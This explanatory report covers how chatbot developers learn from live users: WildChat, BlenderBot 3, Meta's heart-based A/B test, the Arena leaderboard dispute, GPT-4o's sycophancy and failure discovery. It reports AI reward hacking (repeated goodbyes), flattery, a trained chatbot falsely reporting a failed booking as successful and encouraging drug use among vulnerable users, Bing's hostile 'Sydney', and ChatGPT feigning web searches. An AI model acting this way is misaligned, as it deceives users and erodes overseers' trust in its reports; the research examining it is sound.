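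The 213 conversations also contained only safe contexts, so the 94.4% is weak evidence of how BlenderBot 3x handled hostile users. In separate safety experiments, an updated classifier scored 98.4 out of 100 at detecting unsafe messages in the public conversations, compared with 51.4 for the old one. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the old classifier had already screened the chatbot's messages, and any unsafe message that reached a user was one it had missed. The new classifier was no better on most older test sets and worse on one.

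Xu and colleagues also tried to teach the small model to change the subject when a conversation became unsafe. When they trained it on one stock reply, it used that reply far too often, and the share of its replies that the reward model rated as good fell to 39.7%. Varying the wording and using the Cringe loss to discourage such replies in safe conversations worked best. The share rated as good returned to 90.4%, and the safety classifier classified 99.6% of the model's replies in the most hostile conversations as safe, up from 64.2% for the original small model.

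### ChatGPT's logs and a public substitute

Outsiders can't make the same calculations for ChatGPT. In its notices, OpenAI tells users that it may review their conversations and train on many of them, but not how many it has used, how it selects and labels them, or how much they have improved its models. Xu and colleagues noted in 2023 that no publication explained ChatGPT's method in detail and that academic researchers had no access to data from commercial chatbots. The version released in November 2022 had not learned from public ChatGPT conversations, because none existed before the release.

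Companies often keep chatbot conversations private, so Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered a public dataset, *WildChat*. They paid OpenAI for access to its models through the API and opened two free chatbots to the public. Users didn't need an account but had to agree twice to the collection and release of their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes a later release, WildChat-4.8M, which runs to July 2025 and leaves out conversations flagged as toxic. Neither release includes user ratings.

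WildChat shows what some people do with ChatGPT when no researcher sets them a task. In a sample of English conversations, 62% of first requests were for help with writing, including creative writing, and only 7% were about code. At least one of two automatic detectors flagged 10.5% of users' messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. Toxic replies from ChatGPT dropped sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attributed mainly to an update by OpenAI. The WildChat data can't show whether OpenAI used its own logs to make that update.

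The free service attracted a different mix of people from ChatGPT. *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that anonymous access may have encouraged sensitive or forbidden requests, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users account for an unusually large share of the data. A model trained on WildChat will therefore suit WildChat's users better than ChatGPT's, which is a version of the problem that public data should solve.

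To test whether the raw logs were useful for training, Zhao and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model (7 billion weights) to imitate the replies in them. It averaged 6.35 out of 10 on a benchmark graded by GPT-4, compared with 6.26 for Meta's own chat version of the model and 7.94 for GPT-3.5. But most of the replies came from GPT-3.5, a much better chatbot, so the result may be due more to copying a stronger model than to learning from users.

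The same approach later made a newer model worse. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on replies from selected WildChat conversations. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Qwen3-4B was already better than some of the chatbots in the logs, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the selected conversations. Old replies become less useful for training as models improve, so recent work has concentrated on what users wrote.

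### Learning from the user's next message

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a model to classify users' messages in WildChat. About 27% opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, and 27% retried an earlier request with feedback, such as a correction or a request for more detail. About 1% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of users' messages contained such feedback.

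The researchers had a Llama model use each correction to rewrite the reply that had prompted it. They then trained the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. When ten people compared replies from before and after this training, they preferred the later ones 73% of the time.

Much of this gain came without the corrections. With OpenAI's o3 model as judge, the original Llama model beat ChatGPT's logged replies in 31% of comparisons. Jin and colleagues trained one version on new replies written without the user's feedback, and it won 47%. The version that used the feedback won 55%. The users' requests were therefore useful even without their corrections, which added about a third of the total gain.

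Kleine Buening and colleagues found a way to learn from corrections without writing new replies. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the chatbot answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only one word. The method shows the model this complaint and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its earlier answer. The training signal for a token is

log(probability with the complaint) − log(probability without it)

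The signal is negative for the unwanted words after "YES", so training makes such words less likely. If the user's next message has nothing to do with the reply, the two probabilities are almost equal and the model hardly changes.

The researchers applied this method to 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B, a somewhat larger model, improved on all five measures, including a rise from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0. When trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead, it reached 50.7% on that benchmark and got slightly worse at maths and coding. These gains are modest, but they required no ratings or paid labels. However, the method cannot distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to make the model misbehave.

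In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read the conversations, they saw users praising chatbots for complying with improper requests, sometimes to encourage the chatbots to go further. A developer that rewarded praised replies would reward some of this compliance. The researchers therefore used only complaints, and had a stronger model write improved replies that took the complaints into account. Training on these replies helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

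### Whether the noise cancels the benefit

The objection that public data are too polluted to learn from is largely right about raw logs. Imitating BlenderBot 3's users made the small model worse, and most of the benefit came only after the team selected which data to use. Jin and colleagues gained only 2.5 points on their main measure when they used every rewrite, but 23.4 when they kept the ones a reward model judged good.

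How much filtering a dataset needs depends on the setting. In LIGHT, even the worst conversations were useful, since removing them lowered accuracy slightly, from 87.1% to 86.7%. The game gave players stars for writing well, an incentive that BlenderBot 3's visitors didn't have.

Selection also has drawbacks that advocates of public data tend to leave out. Meta's best filter for BlenderBot 3 was a reward model that depended on crowdworkers' labels, so the release reduced the need for paid annotators without removing it. Reward models trained on users' conversations can also fail in ways that are hard to notice. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chatbot whose developers released eight further versions after its public launch in July 2024, using feedback and reward models to improve each one. Most versions made people chat more, which is a different goal from making the replies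 better. But when the developers compared version 12 with other versions, a reward model trained on users' conversations rated it higher more than 70% of the time, while real users engaged with it less. The developers concluded that they had fitted the chatbot too closely to the conversations in their training data. They now also check each version with a second reward model, trained on conversations from inside the company, and treat a large disagreement between the two as a warning.

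## Testing models on live users, and what the tests miss

The social chatbot's developers learned that their reward model was wrong about version 12 because they also had figures from real users. The most reliable way to get such figures is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions. If users could choose, the most enthusiastic might pick the new version and raise its ratings even if the model were no better. If the developer switched everyone over on the same day, a school holiday or a news story could change the figures. With random assignment, the groups differ only by version and by chance, and statistics can estimate how large the chance differences are likely to be.

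### A test with hearts

Developers rarely publish enough about an A/B test for outsiders to follow the calculations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives that detail for a test of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant. Users could press on a reply to give it a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million past replies to predict which replies would get hearts, then used it to train new versions of the assistant. All three versions in the test had rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). The predicted hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one.

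They chose hearts as their measure because the meaning is clear and because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This is only a correlation, and someone who already likes a chatbot may both send hearts and come back.

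Hearts are also rare, at about one per thousand replies, so the test had to be large. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. At the published rates, a million replies would have earned the baseline about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. For rare events like these, the typical size of a chance difference between two counts is roughly

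standard error = √(hearts for one version + hearts for the other)

The gap of 97 hearts between the baseline and the moderate version is 2.1 times its standard error of about 46. If the two versions were equally popular, chance would produce a gap at least that big about 3% of the time. The aggressive version's gap of 280 is almost six standard errors, which chance would practically never produce. With only 100,000 prompts per version, the moderate version would have led by about 10 hearts with a standard error of 14, and Meta could not have distinguished that lead from chance.

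The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one person may write dozens and give hearts often. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat larger, which matters for the moderate version's result but hardly for the aggressive version's.

The training did increase the number of hearts, mainly by making the assistant more cheerful. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The assistant also learned to say goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people tend to give one at the end of a pleasant chat. The share of replies with "bye" rose from 0.7% in the baseline to 2.8% in the aggressive version, which sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. This is called reward hacking, which means that a model raises its score in a way the developer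 didn't intend.

A separate reward model, trained on paid annotators' judgements of helpfulness, scored the moderate version 4% below the baseline and the aggressive version 16% below. The count of hearts did not reflect this loss, and Meta would have picked the aggressive version if it had relied on hearts alone.

Han and colleagues also found a way to run fewer live tests. They had their heart-predicting model score ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts, and the scores had a 0.95 correlation with the changes in hearts measured in A/B tests. A developer could therefore screen out unpopular versions before releasing them to any users. But Han and colleagues warned that longer-term measures, such as whether people keep using the assistant, are much harder to predict.

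### Blind votes between rivals

An A/B test like Meta's compares versions that one company controls, and that company decides whether to publish the result. Public arenas compare models from different companies. The best-known arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company called Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, sees replies from two models side by side, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The models' names are hidden so that a famous brand can't sway the vote.

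A simple win rate would flatter a model that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks sports teams. It gives every model a rating, and on the scale familiar from chess (the Elo scale) the ratings translate into expected votes like this:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Suppose A has 1,300 points and B has 1,200. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is 0.56. A's chance of winning is therefore 1/(1 + 0.56), or 64%. A gap of 200 points gives 76%, and equal ratings give 50%. A computer finds the ratings by searching for the set of numbers that makes the recorded votes most likely.

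This lets Arena rank two models that voters have never compared directly, as long as a chain of other comparisons connects them. If A beats B and B beats C, the method assumes that A would beat C. That is reasonable if voters mostly agree about what makes a reply good, but less reasonable if programmers prefer one model and poets another. The method also assumes that the votes fairly represent each model's performance, and a 2025 dispute was largely about whether they did.

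### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million Arena votes and 243 models. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of their models under false names and published a score only for the one they chose to release. They counted 27 such versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. They saw none from academic laboratories.

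Publishing the best of many scores exaggerates quality even if all the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck and the highest usually includes the most. To show this, the researchers secretly entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. By the formula above, a 17-point lead corresponds to winning 52.4% of votes instead of 50%.

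Arena correctly replied that the two scores' margins of error overlapped, so the test gave no evidence of a real difference. But this doesn't answer the criticism. The copies were identical, so the difference had to be luck, and a company free to publish either score could get a higher rank by choosing the higher one.

It is less certain how much a developer could gain by testing many versions. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper gives inconsistent figures: about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in after release. Arena seems to be right about the gain from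 luck alone, though 11 points can still move a model up a few places where scores are close.

New votes do not erase a real difference between versions. When the researchers entered two different versions of another model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Arena thought it was good that companies could find their best version this way, but the version that wins the most votes may not be the most useful. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report on the dispute, described how Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place in April 2025 with a version "optimized for conversationality". The public version was slightly different, and many people were puzzled by the high ranking. Willison complained that Arena's first response did not address the practice of choosing the best of many hidden scores, which gave companies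 a reason to game the ranking.

The paper's other main complaint was about unequal access to data. Every vote starts with a user's prompt, and a company that runs its own model for Arena sees all the prompts sent to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while the 41 models whose makers published everything about them had received 8.9% between them. Arena countered that open models accounted for 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about what counts as "open", because Arena also included models with downloadable weights, such as Llama. Adding Singh and colleagues' figure for those models to their 8.9% gives 38.6%.

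Such data can help a company do well on similar prompts. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from none to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts judged by a language model, so the result isn't direct evidence about human votes. The researchers noted that ArenaHard's rankings correlate very closely with Arena's.

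Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena. Arena said that any company could test as many versions as Arena's capacity allowed, under a policy published in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It promised to state the rule more clearly and to mark retired models. If a company tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

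### Arenas in 2026

The dispute did not hurt Arena's business. According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), people had submitted more than 10 million comparisons by June 2026, and Arena's annualised revenue had reached $100 million. The revenue comes from a service, introduced in September 2025, that sells detailed analyses based on users' judgements to AI developers and other businesses, so the company running the public leaderboard is paid by some of the developers it ranks.

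*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported in October that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion and that it had begun to measure factual accuracy and how well models carry out longer tasks. Visitors can now have competing models build a web page or a game, and judge the result. Arena also added a ranking for alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits what people intend. *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, listed three of the failures this ranking counts: doing something the user didn't ask for, attributing statements to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished a task that isn't finished. A voter comparing two polished replies could easily miss all of these, so by adding the ranking Arena is acknowledging that preference votes don't capture everything that matters.

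### The page is part of the test

The page around a chatbot can affect even a fair vote. When Behrooz and colleagues added an abstract face to the page, the same chatbot seemed more emotionally aware to users. The effects on their twelve other measures were less certain. People who saw the face rated the chat as more engaging (3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2), but this result was borderline (p = 0.05). They also said they were more willing to give feedback (4.1, compared with 3.6), but with only 20 people in each group, that difference could well be chance (p = 0.19).

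If two companies collect ratings on their own pages, nobody can tell how much of the difference in ratings comes from the models. A/B tests and arenas largely avoid this problem by using the same page for everything they compare. But the page still influences what people talk about. Behrooz and colleagues expected a chatbot portrayed as a frog to attract a lot of conversation about frogs, and a model's ratings in those conversations may not hold for other topics.

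Some participants did not want to interrupt a conversation to rate it, so a more absorbing version might collect fewer ratings, good or bad, than a duller one. Behrooz and colleagues proposed asking for feedback between topics, when it interrupts less. Participants were paid $100 for a single session in which they said what they would do while a researcher listened, so the study can't show how large the effect on ratings is among ordinary users.

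### OpenAI's update of April 2025

Developers can deal with noise and missing ratings by collecting more data, but more data won't solve the problem when users sincerely approve of something that is bad for them. OpenAI discovered this with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested updates at the time. OpenAI ran automated tests of safety and of skills such as maths and coding, and had experienced staff chat with the model in what it called "vibe checks". It then gave the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test and looked at thumbs up and down, users' choices between paired replies, and patterns of use.

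In the spring of 2025, OpenAI tested a candidate version of ChatGPT that combined several changes, including better use of memory and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Staff called it HH, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). HH stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily, four employees said. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep people talking and praised them extravagantly.

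The accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, though some had felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' positive response.

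OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and it encouraged one user who asked about opening a café for soggy cereal. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday the 27th. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because it had improved at maths, science and coding.

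The A/B test may have correctly shown that most people liked HH, even though the loudest critics hated it. People in the test who received a compliment also couldn't easily tell that everyone else was getting one. After the release, they could compare replies online and see that the praise was worthless because every business idea got it.

OpenAI thought that the changes, which had each looked good separately, had together weakened the main reward that limited flattery, and that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the problem worse. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for stopping a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let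 volunteers try a version early, and publish the known limitations of smaller updates.

These commitments changed what could stop a release, but OpenAI still had reasons to care about daily use. In October 2025, according to the Times, the head of ChatGPT circulated a goal to increase daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

### Training for approval

A little arithmetic shows how a mild preference for flattery can grow in training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy more narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user has revealed. The reward model in this kind of training typically learns from pairs of replies, much as Arena learns its ratings from pairs of models. In a standard version of the theory, training then changes the probability of each reply as follows:

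new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time before this training, and the reward model scores agreement one point above correction. With β at 1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of 2.7, and the model agrees 40% of the time. With β at 2, it agrees 65% of the time. The reward model's bias is the same in both cases, so a developer can't judge the danger from the bias alone.

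Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot is trained to win approval from people who can be fooled. They trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played mostly by another copy of the same model. In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. The user couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when told about it. The chatbot learned to report a successful booking or to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted that encouragement.

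It did so even when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave everyone else sensible advice, so an average rating over all users would still look good. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also often missed the change. Adding ordinary safety training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the behaviour, and having another model filter the training conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

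The researchers designed these simulated users to be exploitable, and the descriptions of the vulnerable ones clearly hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to single out vulnerable users, but not how often this would happen with real users, who give weaker hints.

Evidence from real users is less dramatic but points in the same direction. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could lead people to false beliefs, to judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions against their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate sample of over 500,000 rated interactions, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk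 of any of the three.

Ratings were also above average when people showed signs of having adopted a false belief. They were well below average when people had acted against their own values because of what Claude said, for instance by sending a message it had drafted, because those users often expressed regret. A thumbs down therefore depends on the user noticing the harm, which people who have come to believe something false usually don't.

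The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful replies, then used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among them. This selection made harmful replies neither much more nor much less common. The added training apparently offset the bias in users' raw approval, but did not make the model strongly favour less harmful replies.

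### What a live test can settle

A large A/B test is very good at showing that a change to a model affected what users do, such as how they rate replies or how often they return or ask again. An arena vote is good evidence of which reply people prefer when they see both. That preference is most of what matters for a joke, a tone of voice or the layout of a web page, but for a medical answer or a booking it matters only as far as the user can check the result.

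Some of the gaps are practical, and developers can close them. They can run a test for months instead of days, ask people later whether they regret following the advice, and look at vulnerable users separately. They can also count rare harms if the test is large enough. Suppose a new version doubled the rate of seriously misleading conversations from 0.05% to 0.1%. With 10,000 conversations per version, that would mean about 5 cases compared with 10, which could easily be chance. With a million per version, it would mean about 500 compared with 1,000, which is a clear difference. But the developer would see it only if it had planned before the test to look for misleading conversations and could recognise them without relying on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

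## Finding failures that testing missed

An A/B test measures only the outcomes a developer has chosen to count. Developers also release chatbots to learn about failures they were not counting. This is safety discovery, which means learning from real use about harmful behaviour that pre-release tests missed or misjudged.

Nobody had written tests for some of these failures because nobody had thought of them. In November 2025, for example, ChatGPT began using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Other failures are familiar, but nobody knows how often they happen. Meta knew that BlenderBot 3 would sometimes be offensive, but it could only guess how often. Some harms, such as growing dependence on the chatbot, build up over weeks and may not be visible in any single reply.

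To measure a known kind of failure, a developer mainly needs many ordinary messages. Finding a new kind also requires someone to recognise it as a failure, and detecting harm that develops slowly requires following the same people over time.

### How many messages it takes

Suppose a failure occurs in a fraction p of a chatbot's messages. Each message avoids it with probability 1 − p, so for n independent messages

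chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs once in 200,000 messages, a test of 10,000 messages has about a 5% chance of catching it. In its first three and a half months, BlenderBot 3 sent 2.76 million messages to users who shared their conversations. That many messages would contain about 14 such failures, and the chance of there being none would be about one in a million.

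A test that finds no failures therefore only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. By the rule of three, if n messages contain no failures, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. This follows from the same formula, because at a rate of 3/n the chance of seeing no failures is about 5%. After 10,000 messages without a failure, the failure could still occur once in every 3,333 messages. A service that answers a billion messages a day could produce 300,000 failures a day without contradicting the test. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages, a developer would need to test about 600,000.

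The calculation also assumes that test messages resemble those of real users. Xu and colleagues reported that BlenderBot 3's safety classifier scored between 80 and 94 out of 100 on four older test sets, but 51 on the public's conversations, which it had already screened.

Red-teamers deliberately depart from ordinary use. If their prompts trigger a failure 100 times as often as ordinary messages do, 10,000 of their prompts are as likely to reveal it as a million ordinary messages, and the chance of catching the rare failure rises from 5% to over 99%. But red-teamers need a rough idea of what they are looking for, and their success rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users will run into the problem.

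Developers can also get more information out of each test prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely a prompt was to produce a harmful reply, even when that probability was tiny. They then extrapolated from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the riskiest in a much larger set. They converted each probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

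Their method assumes that the highest score rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces a harmful reply once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under this method it should shrink by a third again with every further tenfold increase. The predicted rate for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts is therefore about 10^−1.8, or one harmful reply in 60 attempts, although the original test might not have produced any.

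Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on requests to Claude models for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. Only about a third of the forecasts were too low, and overestimating risk is the better error in a safety test. But each forecast relied on only ten prompts, and most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer as a stand-in for the wider risk. The method also requires someone to specify the harmful behaviour beforehand, so it can estimate how common a known failure will be but cannot reveal a new one.

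### What users report

A developer can learn from a failure in the logs only after somebody notices it. BlenderBot 3's published data allow a rough estimate of how many failures its users reported.

Crowdworkers who judged a sample of the chatbot's messages called 1.1% of them inappropriate. Applied to all 2.76 million messages, that is about 30,000. Users marked only 2,272 messages as inappropriate, and crowdworkers judged 45.8% of those to be good. That leaves about 1,230 that both groups disliked, or 4% of the estimated total. The true share is probably lower, because crowdworkers may have judged some of the 1,230 bad for another reason, such as not making sense. (Xu and colleagues also give a flagging rate of 0.1%, which doesn't quite match their count. Using the rate instead raises the 4% to 5%.)

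Crowdworkers and users may have disagreed about what is inappropriate, but this can't explain much of the gap. Even if every flag had been correct, the flags would have amounted to 7.5% of the estimated total.

Users were especially unlikely to report failures in hostile conversations. Crowdworkers found that 2.4% of messages in these conversations were inappropriate, compared with 0.59% in ordinary ones, but users flagged about 0.1% in both. Users who are trying to make a chatbot say something offensive have little reason to report it when it does.

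At launch, Meta AI reported that users had flagged 0.16% of replies as rude or inappropriate. Three days later it reported 0.11%, based on 260,000 messages and feedback from a quarter of the participants. The crowdworkers' rate was ten times as high. Meta wrote of narrowing the gap to "an ideal 0.0 percent", but a flagging rate also falls when users stop flagging bad replies.

The public did find BlenderBot 3's worst statements quickly, though mostly not through the feedback buttons. Meyer (2022) reported in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* that within days of its launch, the chatbot was repeating antisemitic tropes and denying that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election. It also claimed to be a plumber. Meta had warned that the chatbot could be offensive, so the press coverage mainly gave examples of a known problem. The coverage could not show how often the problem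 occurred, because journalists don't report unremarkable replies.

Developers can now have AI models read the logs. OpenAI's Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had models look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened and work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for a small program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows without making a backup. A tester reading the reply might well have missed the fault, which became obvious only when the user ran the program and lost the data.

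Users apparently could not detect some of the failures. In another case, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, in what looked like a possible romance scam. The search found this conversation by luck, because the message expressed distress. It would probably have missed a scam message that expressed no distress, or a user who was happy to be told something false.

OpenAI's older o1 model was not good enough at this work, and GPT-5 did better than o1 or o3. A developer that keeps its logs may therefore find failures in them years later that it couldn't have found at the time.

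### Tay and Bing Chat

Microsoft had two of the most public failures of this kind, seven years apart. The first was Tay, an experimental chatbot that its research arm and Bing search unit launched on Twitter in March 2016. Tay's tweets included misogyny and Holocaust denial, and Microsoft soon withdrew it. Within two days of the launch, the company's head of research had apologised for the chatbot's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

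In its apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft said it had tested Tay with varied groups of users and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked the specific attack that a group of people mounted within Tay's first day. A larger number of cooperative testers would probably not have helped, because the failure depended on people trying to cause it. Developers now routinely employ red-teamers to try to cause such failures before a release. Even so, BlenderBot 3 attracted enough hostile users in 2022 to produce very similar headlines.

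Bing Chat went wrong in a less familiar way, during long conversations. Microsoft added the chatbot to its search engine in February 2023, in a limited preview for selected people in 169 countries. After a week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that users had given 71% of the answers a thumbs up, but that in conversations of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into an unintended tone. The company thought that long conversations made the model mix up which question it was answering, and that it tended to copy the user's tone.

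This was a mild description. According to Axios' *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing* (2023), the chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for Kevin Roose of the New York Times, and said it was tired of its users. The 71% figure did not reflect this because most people asked a few questions and left. For a failure that depends on length, the n in the detection formula is the number of long conversations. A test of 10,000 messages in conversations of five questions each contains no long conversations, so it cannot find the problem.

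Microsoft also had not fully foreseen why people would talk to a search engine for so long. It found that people were using the chat for what it called social entertainment, and wrote that building such a product "can't be done solely in the lab". Fortune (2023) reported that its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said after reading Roose's conversation that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

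But Microsoft's own testing had already produced the same behaviour. According to Fortune, a user in India wrote on the company's support forum on 23 November 2022 that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Matsakis (2023) traced the exchange to a company test in India (*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). Microsoft confirmed to Al-Sibai that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature it had begun testing, with earlier models, more than a year before (*Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It*).

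Scott may have been right about the laboratory, since the Indian tester was a member of the public. The case for the wider launch is weaker, because a tester in a small trial had reported the failure in writing at least ten weeks earlier. Microsoft could reasonably have hoped that a newer model would behave better, but it needed to check that model for the reported hostility in conversations long enough to bring it out.

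### Harms that build up over weeks

The most informative figures on slow harms come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates how many users showed signs of serious distress.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
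| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (Zeff, 2025). The percentages correspond to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups, with some overlap. A trial with 1,000 users would on average include fewer than one person a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it could show little about how such people fare over several months.

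OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially. When the messages being counted are rare, a small change in the detector's error rate can alter the estimate more than a real change among users would. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of these messages while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. In a million messages, it will make 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. The clinicians OpenAI consulted also agreed on which replies were good in only 71% to 77% of cases.

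The table counts people in distress, whatever the cause. Many would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and some may have turned to it because of how they felt. To learn whether ChatGPT made people worse, OpenAI would have to follow them over time and compare them with similar people who didn't use it or used a different version. Releasing ChatGPT gave OpenAI a chance to find harms that develop slowly, but a weekly count can't show how much harm, if any, ChatGPT caused.

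OpenAI was also slow to use this opportunity. In October 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch and six months after the episode of flattery by GPT-4o, it announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. It was still working on better benchmarks for distress when it released GPT-5 that August, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). On a new test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the August version of GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted 27% of the time, compared with 92% for a version updated in October. OpenAI picked hard cases for this test, so the 27% is a poor guide to how the model handled ordinary conversations. But the size of the improvement suggests that much of the problem was fixable once the company had defined it and begun to measure it.

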